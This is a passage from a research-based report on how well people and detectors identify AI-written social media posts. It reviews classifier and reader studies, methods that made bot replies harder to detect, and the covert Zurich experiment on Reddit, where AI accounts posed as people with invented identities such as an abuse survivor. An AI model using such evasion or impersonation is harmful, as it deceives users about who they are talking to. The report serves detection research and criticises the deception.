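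In Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023), a news article from Stanford University's institute for AI research, Hancock compares this to telling whether an American comes from the East Coast or the Midwest, which takes the listener no effort. The article adds that developers might combine an accent with watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the text for software to find. (It also lists informal, conversational language among the features that readers wrongly took as human. That is true of contractions, but conversational words were one of the few cues readers got right.)

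The proposal suits companies that don't want to deceive anyone. A customer service bot or a travel assistant loses little by sounding like a machine, and its users would know they were talking to one. Claude's polish in the LinkedIn experiment may have worked as an accidental accent, but readers still labeled fewer than half of its versions as AI, so a deliberate accent would have to be much stronger.

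A recognizable AI writing style would do much less against people who want their bots to pass as human. Radivojevic and colleagues point out that malicious users can avoid watermark detection by choosing a model without a watermark, and they could avoid a recognizable style the same way. Many capable models are free to download and modify, so a rule for the large companies wouldn't cover every model people can run. A style that readers can notice is also easier to remove than a hidden pattern, because the person posting the text knows what to look for.

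A widely adopted accent could even help such people. Once readers are used to AI text with the accent, they may take its absence as a sign of a human author. In signal detection terms, readers would get better at recognising accented texts but might also shift their cutoff and suspect fewer of the unaccented ones. Nobody has tested how large this effect would be. Jakesch and colleagues did not test an accent either, so its benefits are equally uncertain.

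An AI accent would also cause problems for posts that a model has only altered. Someone who asks a model to correct a post in a second language wants to sound like a competent writer of that language, but an accent would mark the whole post as artificial even if every idea in it was theirs. Jakesch and colleagues recognise that disclosure is hard to apply when AI only modifies a person's message. An accent doesn't solve this problem, because a reader can't tell from it how much of the text the model supplied.

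If developers based the accent on what readers already find machine-like, it would include long words and an impersonal tone. Some people write that way, and in the profile experiments humans used long words more often than the models did. Readers would correctly identify more AI texts, but they would also have a better reason to doubt a person who writes formally. An invented style that no human uses would avoid this problem, but readers would have to learn it, and people might start imitating it for fun.

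## What measurably separates AI posts from human posts

Readers who can't pick out AI posts may be overlooking real differences, or there may be hardly any differences to notice. Software can help decide which. If a program can sort posts that readers can't, the posts differ in ways the readers miss. A program's failure is weaker evidence that the posts are alike, because a better program might succeed.

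### How a program learns to sort posts

A *classifier* is a program that assigns items to groups. To train one, researchers collect posts whose source they know, usually half human and half AI, and set some aside. The program scores each remaining post on how likely it is to be AI-written. The training procedure compares these scores with the correct answers and slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers to bring its next scores closer. After many rounds, the researchers test the program on the posts they set aside, because it may have memorised the others.

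Most of these classifiers start from a small language model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, that already captures many patterns in how words go together. The classifier then learns from any difference between the AI and human posts it is trained on, including accidental differences in how researchers assembled the two sets. Researchers don't specify features such as emojis or sentence length.

### Replies from nine models

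In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, reply to real messages on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Eight were small (4 to 8 billion parameters), and the ninth was Llama 3.1 70B. The models wrote as particular users, following descriptions that GPT-4o had prepared from those users' earlier replies. The researchers then trained a BERT classifier to distinguish the models' replies from real ones.

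It was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. With equal numbers of human and AI replies and no bias towards either answer, that corresponds to a d′ of at least 2.1 (calculated here). Readers of single posts have mostly scored below 0.8.

To identify the differences, the researchers trained a second classifier on features that people can interpret, such as word counts, emojis and a toxicity score, which is a program's estimate of how hostile a text is. Toxicity was among the most useful features for nearly every model. Hashtags and emojis also helped on X, and the number and length of words helped on Bluesky and Reddit. The researchers separately compared vocabulary and found that people and models differed in their use of words for positive emotion, affection and optimism.

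Pagan and colleagues conclude that emotional tone is the clearest mark of AI authorship. Their ranking measures only how much each feature helped the classifier. It does not show whether people or models scored higher on a feature, so it does not establish that the models were too polite.

Some of the 85% may also come from the instructions. The researchers asked the models for one-sentence replies, but people on Reddit often write more. A classifier could rely on that difference in length without learning anything about how AI writes when its length isn't limited.

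### Making the replies sound more human

The researchers then tried to make the models harder to detect. Showing a model some of the user's own replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 points, and adding related posts from the user's past lowered it by another 2 to 10 points. The description of the user's personality had made little difference. *Fine-tuning*, training a model further on a particular kind of text, made some models harder to detect and others easier.

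Even with the best combination for each model, the classifier was right 75–85% of the time on the hardest-to-detect models. Picking the most human-looking of 20 drafts usually lowered its accuracy by another 5 to 10 percentage points. Pagan and colleagues summarise the results as 70–80% accuracy (a d′ of roughly 1.0 to 1.7), and accuracy stayed above 50% for every model.

Posts were harder to detect when they came from models without the extra training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. Size didn't help models avoid detection, since Llama 3.1 70B did no better than much smaller ones. This fits the earlier experiments, in which readers had trouble identifying posts by Phi-2 and Gemma.

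Among the remaining differences, average word length became the most useful feature on all three platforms. Toxicity gained importance on X and Reddit, where it was now among the top three features, but lost importance on Bluesky. So emotional tone is better described as the hardest difference to remove than as the strongest one in every case. Readers would also probably notice an absence of insults more easily than words that are longer by a fraction of a letter on average.

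AI replies that were harder to detect were also less similar to what the real user had said. Pagan and colleagues see this as a basic conflict between sounding human and expressing what a person would mean. The conflict matters to social scientists who want models to stand in for real people, but it would matter little to someone running a bot, who doesn't need to reproduce a particular person's answer.

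In *AI Is Failing at the Most Hilarious Task Imaginable*, a Futurism article about the study, Wilkins suggests that "a little basic human judgement" would also expose the bots. The study didn't test human readers, and in the Collective Turing Test people chose correctly only 61% of the time. Pagan and colleagues think readers overlook the emotional and structural differences, but they didn't test this either.

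### Ordinary and fine-tuned tweets

*When Detection Fails* allows a comparison between detection programs and people because it tested both on tweets from the same models. The researchers collected 11,000 human tweets on 11 controversial topics, all from before March 2022, and generated 505,159 AI tweets with two GPT and two Llama models. Some of the AI tweets came from the ordinary versions of these models, and others came from versions fine-tuned on a small set of real tweets about other topics.

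The table gives accuracy on equal numbers of human and AI tweets. One detector was a RoBERTa classifier trained and tested on tweets from the same model. The other was GPTZero, a commercial product, which the researchers did not modify. The fine-tuned versions are those with the larger training set.

| Model | Trained classifier, ordinary | Trained classifier, fine-tuned | GPTZero, ordinary | GPTZero, fine-tuned |
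|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.0% | 83.8% | 82.2% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.2% | 80.3% | 91.2% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.7% | 74.1% | 97.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o | 99.9% | 71.6% | 94.5% | 49.4% |

The ordinary tweets were almost perfectly separable, and many of the differences were visible in the text. GPT-4o's tweets averaged about 210 characters, against 140 for people's. They had fewer offensive words, which supports the idea that models are too polite. They also had far more emojis. In a random pair of one GPT-4o tweet and one human tweet, the GPT-4o tweet would have more emojis about 96% of the time (calculated from the published effect size, counting ties as half). Emoji use alone gives a d′ of about 2.5.

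Llama 3 8B used "believe" far more than people did, largely because it often opened tweets with "Can't believe". A single tweet that starts this way looks normal.

Fine-tuning removed most of these differences. GPT-4o's tweets shrank to about 150 characters, their emoji use came close to the human level, and the models began to swear about as often as people. The classifier could still tell the two kinds of tweet apart with 71.6% accuracy, a d′ of about 1.1. This was after the researchers had removed links and mentions of other users, which the fine-tuned models imitated badly. With these left in, accuracy was 79.2%.

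The classifier is less useful than even 71.6% suggests. When the researchers let it wrongly flag only 1% of human tweets, it caught 12.9% of the tweets from the fine-tuned GPT-4o. At that setting, if 50 of 1,000 tweets came from this model and people wrote the rest, it would flag about six of the model's tweets and about ten of the human ones.

### The same kinds of tweet shown to people

For the human part of the study, the researchers recruited 250 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. One group of 130 made 3,640 judgments on a mix of human tweets and tweets from the ordinary GPT-4o. The other 120 made 3,360 judgments on a mix of human tweets and tweets from the fine-tuned version.

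The two check tweets contained obvious chatbot phrases such as "As an AI assistant". Excluding the people who called either one human (51 in the first group and 43 in the second) left 2,212 and 2,156 judgments, respectively.

| Who judged | Ordinary GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on that model's tweets | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

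The difference between the two groups of readers is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0007). The paper doesn't give separate hit and false alarm rates, so d′ is calculated here by assuming that readers favoured neither answer. It was about 0.6 for the ordinary tweets and 0.2 for the fine-tuned ones.

The 53.9% accuracy may be even closer to guessing than it looks. Apart from the check tweets, each person judged 15 human tweets and 13 AI ones, so answering "human" every time would have been right 53.6% of the time.

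For ordinary GPT-4o tweets, readers clearly missed real differences. Some knew what to look for. When asked which cues they had used, participants mentioned too many emojis and hashtags, formal or neutral language, good grammar and generic content. Perhaps only a few relied on emojis, or their threshold for "too many" was too high. Participants may also have been careless. More than a third failed an easy check, and some of those who passed may have been skimming too, so attentive readers might do better than 61%.

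The same cues did little to identify the fine-tuned model's tweets. Those tweets contained fewer hashtags than people's, so a reader who took hashtags as a sign of AI would have suspected the human tweets more often.

### What the classifier knew and the readers didn't

The classifier had an advantage over ordinary readers because it was trained on thousands of labelled tweets, including AI tweets from the same model used in the test. The readers in the study saw no labelled examples. On a real platform, only a bot's operator knows which model the bot uses, and the operator has no reason to share a fine-tuned one.

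Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers removed this advantage. Classifiers trained only on tweets from ordinary models were right 50–51% of the time on the fine-tuned GPT-4o, slightly below the readers' 53.9%. Training on tweets from *other* fine-tuned models raised accuracy to 60–69%. The researchers conclude that detection isn't feasible when the exact model is private. That is fair as practical advice, but 69% on an even mix, where guessing would score 50%, means that part of the signal carries over from one fine-tuned model to another.

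Readers fail to recognize an ordinary chatbot's tweets because they overlook many of the differences from human ones. When a fine-tuned model writes the tweets, the differences are small, and even a program needs the right examples to find them.

### Why one post holds so little evidence

Many of the differences between human and AI text are differences in how often something happens, and a short post gives it few chances to happen. Swearing is a good example. About 3.5% of the human tweets in *When Detection Fails* contained profanity, while the ordinary models almost never swore. A swear word was therefore strong evidence of a human author, but more than 96% of human tweets didn't have one. In 100 tweets written at the average human rate, at least one would contain profanity about 97% of the time. (Real people vary, of course, and some never swear.)

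Longer posts are easier to classify for the same reason. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on messages in which two open-weight models imitated real Reddit and Telegram users. They measured performance by *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen AI message gets a higher AI score than a randomly chosen human one. As in a forced choice between two posts, guessing gives 0.5. Their best classifier had an AUC of 0.92 for messages of up to 50 characters and 0.99 for those over 150. Binoculars, a tool that measures how predictable a text is to language models and needs no training on labelled examples, scored 0.62 and 0.78 on the same two groups.

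Some posts are too short to score for AI text. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) left ten of 90 comparison communities out of its check for AI text because they had no long enough posts from one of the study's periods.

Short posts can be easier to identify when a reader sees several from the same account. Suppose some habit appears in 60% of an AI account's posts and 40% of a person's. A reader who sees one post and answers "AI" whenever the habit appears will be right 60% of the time. With more posts, the reader can answer "AI" if the habit appears in more than half of them.

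| Posts from the account | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

In 25 posts, an AI account will show the habit about 15 times and a person about ten times. Chance typically shifts each count by two or three, so the gap is usually large enough to distinguish the two, even though each post is no more revealing than it would be on its own.

The table treats each post as independent evidence. Under a similar assumption, *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that the best possible detector can always succeed with enough text if human and AI writing differ at all. Building that detector would require knowing exactly how they differ, which nobody does. Detection takes more text when a person writes some of an account's posts, because only the AI-written posts add to the difference.

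Trokhymovych and colleagues tested their classifiers on Fox8-23, a collection of tweets from real accounts whose own posts had revealed them as bots. One classifier's AUC was 0.72 for single tweets and rose to about 0.97 when the researchers averaged its scores over 20 tweets from each account. Twenty fully independent tweets should have raised it above 0.99 (calculated here), so the tweets evidently had some evidence in common.

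These bots were easier to detect than most because they dated from 2023 or earlier and had revealed themselves as bots. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that their classifiers may struggle with more advanced ones. Even on these bots, the same classifier did worse than on single messages from invented bots like those in its training data, where its AUC was 0.96.

### Detectors and real people's posts

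Recent audits show that some detectors do badly on posts they weren't built for. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) started with 3,000 real posts about nine disasters and had Qwen2.5-7B proofread them and write new posts from the same facts. OSM-Det, a detector made for social media, flagged 39.0% of the AI posts and 37.8% of the human ones (counting proofread posts as human), a d′ of about 0.03. Fourteen other combinations of detection method and language model had AUCs between 0.40 and 0.52.

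Retraining part of OSM-Det on disaster posts raised its AUC to 0.82, but much of that came from how the researchers built the collection. A crude classifier using only seven surface features, such as a post's length and whether it had a link or a hashtag, reached an AUC of 0.78 in telling original human posts from the AI posts written from their facts. After Zhou and Zhan removed links, hashtags and similar marks, the retrained detector's AUC on this comparison fell from 0.73 to 0.59. The one-sentence limit may have similarly inflated the accuracy that Pagan and colleagues report.

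False alarms are easier to measure than missed AI posts, because any flag on a post too old to be AI-written is a false alarm. Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, ran a range of detectors on posts from before 2019 and found many false alarms. The detectors also flagged liberal political posts more often than conservative ones. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports more flags on posts from Reddit communities about autism than on those from other communities. That test used a detector OpenAI built for GPT-2, so newer detectors may not share the problem.

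The commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero did much better in a small check for *Synthetic Sources* (2026), making no mistakes on 200 human texts from before 2022, including 50 Reddit posts, or on 200 AI-generated texts. The human texts came from a well-known public benchmark, which may have made them easier for companies that test their products on it. With only 50 Reddit posts, the true false-alarm rate on such posts could still be up to about 6%.

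## Who judges better, and whether practice helps

Average scores don't show how widely readers differ. A few people recognise AI text that most others miss, and readers can improve with practice if they find out the right answer each time. But the best results come from long articles and from several readers voting together, so they are weak evidence of how well one person can judge a single post.

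### Puzzles, empathy and phone habits

In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024) looked for abilities and habits that make people better at recognising AI text. They recruited 203 people in the United States aged 18 to 34, of whom 194 finished the study. They excluded seven of these from the judgment results for pressing the same button nearly every time.

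The 48 human-written texts were about 50 words long and came from Facebook, X and blogs, but not from ordinary users. Thirty were general news items from established news organisations, mostly from 2011 to 2014, and 18 were science items from journals and blogs. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote 48 counterparts in response to simple requests, such as one for a 30-word headline about heart disease. Participants judged all 96 texts one at a time.

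Participants were right 57% of the time on average, recognising 61% of the human texts and 53% of the AI ones. Their average d′ was 0.4. It was higher for general news (0.54) than for science (0.21), perhaps because they were less familiar with how science items usually sound. ChatGPT's texts had a more positive tone than the human ones, but tone made no difference to how often participants recognised the texts.

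After half of the texts, participants also saw two comments on the same topic and picked the one a person had written. They chose correctly 78% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1. Seeing the comments side by side explains little of this improvement, because a reader with a d′ of 0.4 would be right only 61% of the time in a forced choice. The comments must have been easier to tell apart. The researchers had asked ChatGPT for little more than a comment of a certain length in a social media style, and the more carefully prompted comments in the Collective Turing Test were much harder to spot.

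Participants differed in accuracy by more than luck can explain. If all 187 had had the same 57% chance of judging each text correctly, only about one would have scored above 70%, by this report's calculation. About 19 people, the top tenth, did. They are more likely to have real skill than the "best" participants in the Collective Turing Test, who made only about six judgments each.

Chein and colleagues found that *fluid intelligence*, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, predicted success with both the texts and the comments. They measured it with nine visual puzzles. The association is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it isn't large, although they call it strong. People who solved two more puzzles had a d′ about 0.2 higher on average, and the correlation was about 0.3 (both calculated from the published figures).

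Executive control, the ability to ignore distractions, hardly mattered. Participants reported which way an arrow pointed while the arrows around it pointed the same way or the opposite way. How much the conflicting arrows slowed people down was unrelated to how well they judged texts or comments. But people who made fewer mistakes with the arrows did better on the comments. The task is so easy (94% correct on average) that mistakes may mainly reflect inattention. Effort could also explain part of the link with the puzzles, since a careless participant would do badly at everything. Empathy, measured with a questionnaire, made no difference.

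Participants who spent more time on social media, shared more and checked their phones more often were more likely to mistake AI texts for human ones. They weren't clearly worse at telling the two apart, because the drop in d′, the measure of that ability, could be due to chance (p = 0.083). Heavy users may just be more inclined to answer "human". The analysis was exploratory, so the finding needs repeating, and it can't show that phone use causes the mistakes. But it doesn't support the idea that time on social media teaches people to spot AI. Kenny et al. found something similar with Twitter profiles, where more experienced users did worse.

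### Judgment and willingness to share

Participants also rated on a slider how likely they would be to share each text. Their ratings averaged 37.5 for texts they believed a person had written and 33.3 for those they attributed to AI. AI texts that they mistook for human ones scored 38.4, slightly more than human texts they had recognised correctly (36.7). Chein and colleagues conclude that the believed source matters, not the actual one. Liking a text could also have led participants to assume that a person had written it.

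People with a higher d′ were less willing to share texts in general. The researchers emphasise that this link was statistically significant for AI texts (p = 0.013) but not for human ones (p = 0.097). However, both links point in the same direction, and the study doesn't show that one is stronger than the other. Skilled readers may just be more reluctant to share anything. Participants also only rated their willingness to share the texts and didn't actually post them.

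Chein told Temple University that his team was next looking at whether people can learn to pay attention to the right information.

### Learning from immediate answers

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* that people can learn to tell AI text from human text within a single session. They took Czech texts of many kinds, including blogs and fiction, and had GPT-4o continue each from its first 500 words. They then put about 100 words of the continuation next to about 100 words of the original.

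The 254 participants, all native Czech speakers with an average age of 24, each judged 17 of these pairs. For each pair, they chose the text they thought was human and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. One randomly chosen group learned after every pair whether they had been right, but got no advice about what to look for. The other group saw their results only at the end.

The group with feedback was right 65.1% of the time (d′ about 0.5), and the group without it 55.4% (d′ about 0.2). The 65.1% average includes the early pairs, which participants judged before they had learned much. If they improved steadily, the published coefficient implies a rise from about 53% at the start to about 75% at the end (our calculation). Both figures are rough because the actual scores went up and down a good deal. Participants without feedback didn't improve, which suggests that practice alone isn't enough.

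Feedback weakened but didn't remove participants' tendency to assume that the more readable text in a pair was human. They found the AI text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, so anyone who always followed that rule would have been right only about 30% of the time. Several people without feedback were wrong on most pairs, probably because they kept using a bad rule, but no one in the feedback group was wrong on most pairs.

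Average confidence was about the same with feedback (4.2) and without it (4.3), but it matched accuracy better with feedback. Participants without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most certain, with accuracy below 50% at the highest confidence rating. With feedback, people who felt certain were right much more often. The link between higher confidence and lower accuracy in the group without feedback is statistically clear (p = 0.005). The evidence that higher confidence went with higher accuracy in the feedback group is weaker (p = 0.086).

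Feedback made almost no difference in the profile experiments by Jakesch and colleagues. Feedback can only help readers notice differences that exist, and those profiles contained few. Participants also judged one profile at a time, so they never saw a human text beside its AI counterpart. Milička and colleagues used texts from one model and one prompt and tested participants in a single sitting, so their study doesn't show whether the skill lasts or works on other models.

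Age, gender and education made no difference to accuracy in either group. Neither did how often participants used AI.

### People who edit AI text

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, seem to contradict that last result. They paid freelancers to read 60 articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o wrote the other half from the same headlines. Four of the first five readers either didn't use language models or used them only for things other than writing. These four flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written, a d′ of only 0.1. The fifth edited AI text every day and was almost always right.

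The researchers then recruited ten more people with a similar background and tested them on five difficult articles. Five passed and went on to the full set of 60, where four got at least 90% right. These four and the original high scorer became the "experts". On the first set, they flagged 93% of the AI articles and 3% of the human ones, which gives a d′ above 3.

The paper's title suggests that frequent users in general are this good, but six of the ten recruits with the right background didn't qualify. The screening also makes it hard to say how much of the experts' skill came from experience. But the screening can't explain their later results, because they then judged four new sets of 60 articles. These included articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by o1-pro, an OpenAI model from late 2024. In the last set, o1-pro had instructions to avoid the signs of AI that the experts had listed. Across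 all five sets, the experts' majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles.

Individual experts were less reliable. One identified only 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of those meant to pass as human, because this expert took contractions and slang as signs of a human author. Another, who had never used Claude, wrongly flagged as AI 30% of the human articles that were mixed with Claude's.

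The two studies may disagree because they measured different kinds of experience. Milička and colleagues asked how often people used language models for any purpose. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day has little reason to examine its prose, while an editor has to repeatedly notice the same stock phrases to remove them.

Loth and colleagues also report that expertise helps people recognise AI-written news, but their evidence is weaker. They measured expertise by asking participants how familiar they were with fake news, and this familiarity correlated with accuracy at 0.35. But about 98% of the articles were machine-written, so anyone inclined to answer "machine" would score well without being able to tell the difference. Knowing about fake news may make people more suspicious, and so more likely to give that answer.

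The same problem affects their finding that accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 articles, before a decline they attribute to fatigue. Participants may have learned to recognise machine writing, or just become more willing to suspect it. The published counts also conflict, since 1,054 participants judging at least five articles each would have made over 5,000 judgments, not the reported 2,318.

### From long articles to short posts

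The articles that Russell and colleagues used averaged between about 600 and 800 words, at least 12 times as long as the texts in Chein's experiment. Many of the experts' clues need a text of that length. They noticed quotations from different people that all sounded alike, repeated lists of three and vaguely cheerful conclusions. One expert noticed invented names, and about two-thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude included someone named Emily or Sarah. A 50-word post may have no names, quotations or conclusion.

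The square-root rule for independent evidence, used earlier for comment threads, gives a rough estimate of how much length could matter. By that rule, an expert with a d′ of 3.2 for a 640-word article would have a d′ of about 0.9 for a 50-word post. With equal numbers of AI and human posts and no bias toward either answer, the expert would judge about 67% of posts correctly. The real drop could be smaller, because the clues in an article partly repeat each other, or larger, because short posts lack some kinds of clue altogether. Russell and colleagues say they can't make claims about social media posts.

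The experts also read much more carefully than people do when scrolling a feed. They judged 8 to 12 articles an hour, highlighting clues and writing a paragraph to explain each decision.

### When many readers vote

The experts' majority vote did better than any one of them. Voting helps when people make different mistakes, because those who are wrong about a post are usually in the minority. It helps much less when the same cue misleads everyone.

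Suppose a typical reader is right 60% of the time in two invented cases. In the first, every post is equally difficult and readers make their mistakes independently. In the second, 30% of posts contain a misleading cue, and readers judge 25% of those correctly and 75% of the rest, which still averages 60% (0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 25%).

| Readers voting | Independent mistakes | Misleading cue in 30% of posts |
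|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 66% |
| 25 | 85% | 70% |
| 101 | 98% | 70% |

In the last column, a large crowd is almost always right about the ordinary posts and almost always wrong about the misleading ones, so its accuracy can't exceed 70%. Voting can even lower accuracy. If the misleading cue appeared in 60% of posts, a single reader would be right 45% of the time and a large crowd only 40%.

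The experts' majority vote was so accurate partly because each expert looked for different things. One expert missed all of o1-pro's disguised articles, but the others outvoted that person every time.

Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied how members of the subreddit r/RealOrAI pool their judgments about whether images, videos and recordings are AI-made. The results therefore show how pooling works, but not how well it would work for text. Some submitters already know the answer and send it privately to the subreddit's moderation software, which publishes it with the community's overall verdict after 12 hours.

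The community was right about 72% of 285 such items. It flagged 80% of the AI items and 33% of the real ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.3 (calculated here). Unlike readers in most of the text experiments, members tended to answer "AI", perhaps because people who join such a group are looking for fakes. Over the year, they became more likely to call real items AI and seemed to catch more of the AI items, but their overall accuracy didn't change significantly. So they apparently needed less evidence to call an item AI, but didn't get better at telling the two apart.

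Elmas also counted the votes in comments that gave a reason. Individual comments were right 66% of the time. If commenters made independent mistakes, a majority of three would be right about 73% of the time, but it was right only 45% of the time (nine of 20 items). In nine of the 11 wrong verdicts, the majority called a real item AI, as would happen if commenters shared a leaning toward that answer. With four or more comments, the majority was right 85% of the time, but this is based on only 27 items, and items that attract more comments may be easier to judge.

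Discussion has an advantage over voting because one member may find the original source and settle the question. Only 3.9% of the reasoned comments cited a source, compared with 20.6% of the software's summaries of whole discussions. Elmas takes this as evidence that communities pick out the most reliable arguments, but even without such selection, a discussion with six reasoned comments would include at least one source about 21% of the time (calculated here).

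### How confident people are

Americans have been less confident about recognising social media bots than about recognising made-up news. Pew Research Center (2018) asked people who had heard of bots whether they could recognise them, and 47% were at least somewhat confident, but only 7% were very confident. Since 66% of adults had heard of bots, the 47% made up about 31% of all adults. In an earlier survey, 84% of Americans were confident that they could recognise made-up news.

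Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). According to the website New Space Economy, 53% had little or no confidence that they could detect AI-made content, and 12% were extremely or very confident. The question covered pictures and videos as well as text.

A few weeks later, Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content* reported that 57% of American adults were at least somewhat confident. The two surveys differ less than this suggests, because Verasight's figure includes the 41% who chose "somewhat confident". Up to 35% of Pew's respondents may have felt the same, since they fell into neither of the two groups above. O'Rourke's *Can You Identify AI Content?* (2026) reported a CNET survey in which 44% of American social media users were confident that they could recognise AI-made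 or AI-altered content.

These surveys measured confidence without testing whether it was justified, and the experiments suggest that for most people it is a poor guide to accuracy. The four inexperienced readers in the study by Russell and colleagues rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, although their accuracy was close to chance. The experts rated theirs only slightly higher, at 4.4, but they became less sure as the articles got harder to judge. Their average fell to 4.2 for o1-pro's ordinary articles, and in the set that included o1-pro's disguised articles, they gave 15% of their answers the lowest possible confidence rating.

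## Suspicion and missed bots on real platforms

On a real platform, nobody asks people to look for bots. Some researchers have taken known bots and checked whether users noticed them, while others have taken accounts that users suspected and checked whether they were bots. Neither approach gives both a hit rate and a false alarm rate, so this evidence can't show how well ordinary users tell bots from humans.

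### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit community with about 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich secretly used AI-run accounts to join these discussions. The moderators told the community about this on 26 April 2025.

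The team's unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure. Language models wrote 16 possible replies to a post, another model picked one through a knockout tournament, and one of the accounts posted it, usually after about 15 minutes. Some replies drew only on the post. Others also drew on the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from their earlier posts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote both kinds. A third kind came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

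Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, found 1,532 comments from 33 accounts in the archive that the moderators later released, while 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports more than 1,700. The comments were long, with a median of 226 words. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the archived comments, and it classified about 43% as claiming a personal identity or experience. One account wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape, and another claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

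### Whether anyone noticed

According to the draft, users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". But in the Collective Turing Test, people who knew that one of two threads was artificial identified the GPT-4o thread more often than chance. People may well have some ability to recognise AI-written text but not use it unless prompted.

But users who suspected a bot may have scrolled past or written to the moderators privately. The subreddit's extensive civility rules may also discourage open accusations. The draft doesn't explain how the researchers looked for signs of suspicion or report how often users accused human commenters of using AI in the same months. If they almost never did, the lack of accusations against the bots mostly shows how sure people have to be before they accuse anyone.

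The bots also had help that a careless operator wouldn't provide. Each comment was the best of 16 candidates, and a researcher read it before it was posted. The researcher was checking for harmful content but could also have caught a chatbot's stock phrases.

The moderators apparently hadn't noticed the bots either. The journalist Ho (2025) reports that the researchers notified them of the experiment. Jaidka and Ahmed date this to 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended.

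### The persuasion claim

The draft attracted most attention for its claim that the bots were three to six times as persuasive as people.

| Kind of reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Tailored to the poster | 18.0% |
| Based on the post alone | 16.8% |
| Fine-tuned on successful comments | 9.0% |
| Human comments | 2.7% |

The bots commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers excluded every post that later disappeared, leaving 478. They don't say whether they did the same for the human comments. People who delete a post may be less likely to have changed their minds, so excluding these posts could make the bots look more persuasive. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the bots and humans, though. If the three groups were about equal in size, the bots earned roughly 70 deltas. That would still be 6.6% of all 1,061 posts, more than twice the human rate (calculated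 here).

The human figure covers every comment that replied directly to a post, including ones written in ten seconds. Comparing these with the best of 16 long drafts favours the bots. In the draft paper, the tailored replies also rank above 98% of experienced commenters who had already earned many deltas. That comparison is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't separate the quality of the arguments from the effect of invented life stories, such as surviving abuse, which might also have earned a human commenter more deltas.

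The figures don't show that tailoring helped, because the 95% intervals for tailored and untailored replies overlap almost completely (13–25% and 12–23%). A delta also records what someone was willing to say in the thread, and nobody followed up to see whether any change of opinion lasted. Jaidka and Ahmed note that some members of the community questioned whether all the people the bots persuaded were human.

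Even without these problems, the draft would be weak evidence because it is a short, unpublished summary by unnamed researchers, with no sign of peer review. The released archive contains the comments but no record of which model or method produced each one, so outsiders can't repeat the main comparison.

### Objections to the experiment

Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation". The users had not agreed to take part, and the subreddit prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* adds that the instructions to one of the models falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

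Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers apologised for breaking the community's rules but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It considered the risks minimal and declined to block publication, but according to The Decoder, the study will not be published. Reddit's chief legal officer announced legal action.

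The researchers were right that people can't show unprompted suspicion if someone has warned them about bots. But researchers can study such suspicion without experimenting on people who never agreed to join a study. The "Proposition 86" debate in California used invited students. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the subreddit, without posting anything.

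Sarah Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, worried about the experiment's effect on the subreddit. She asked whether people would still trust that they were talking to humans, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't.

### How a search phrase exposed the fox8 botnet

The bots in the fox8 network were discovered because their operator was careless. For *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used to begin refusals. They credit two Twitter users with the idea. The search covered October 2022 to April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts.

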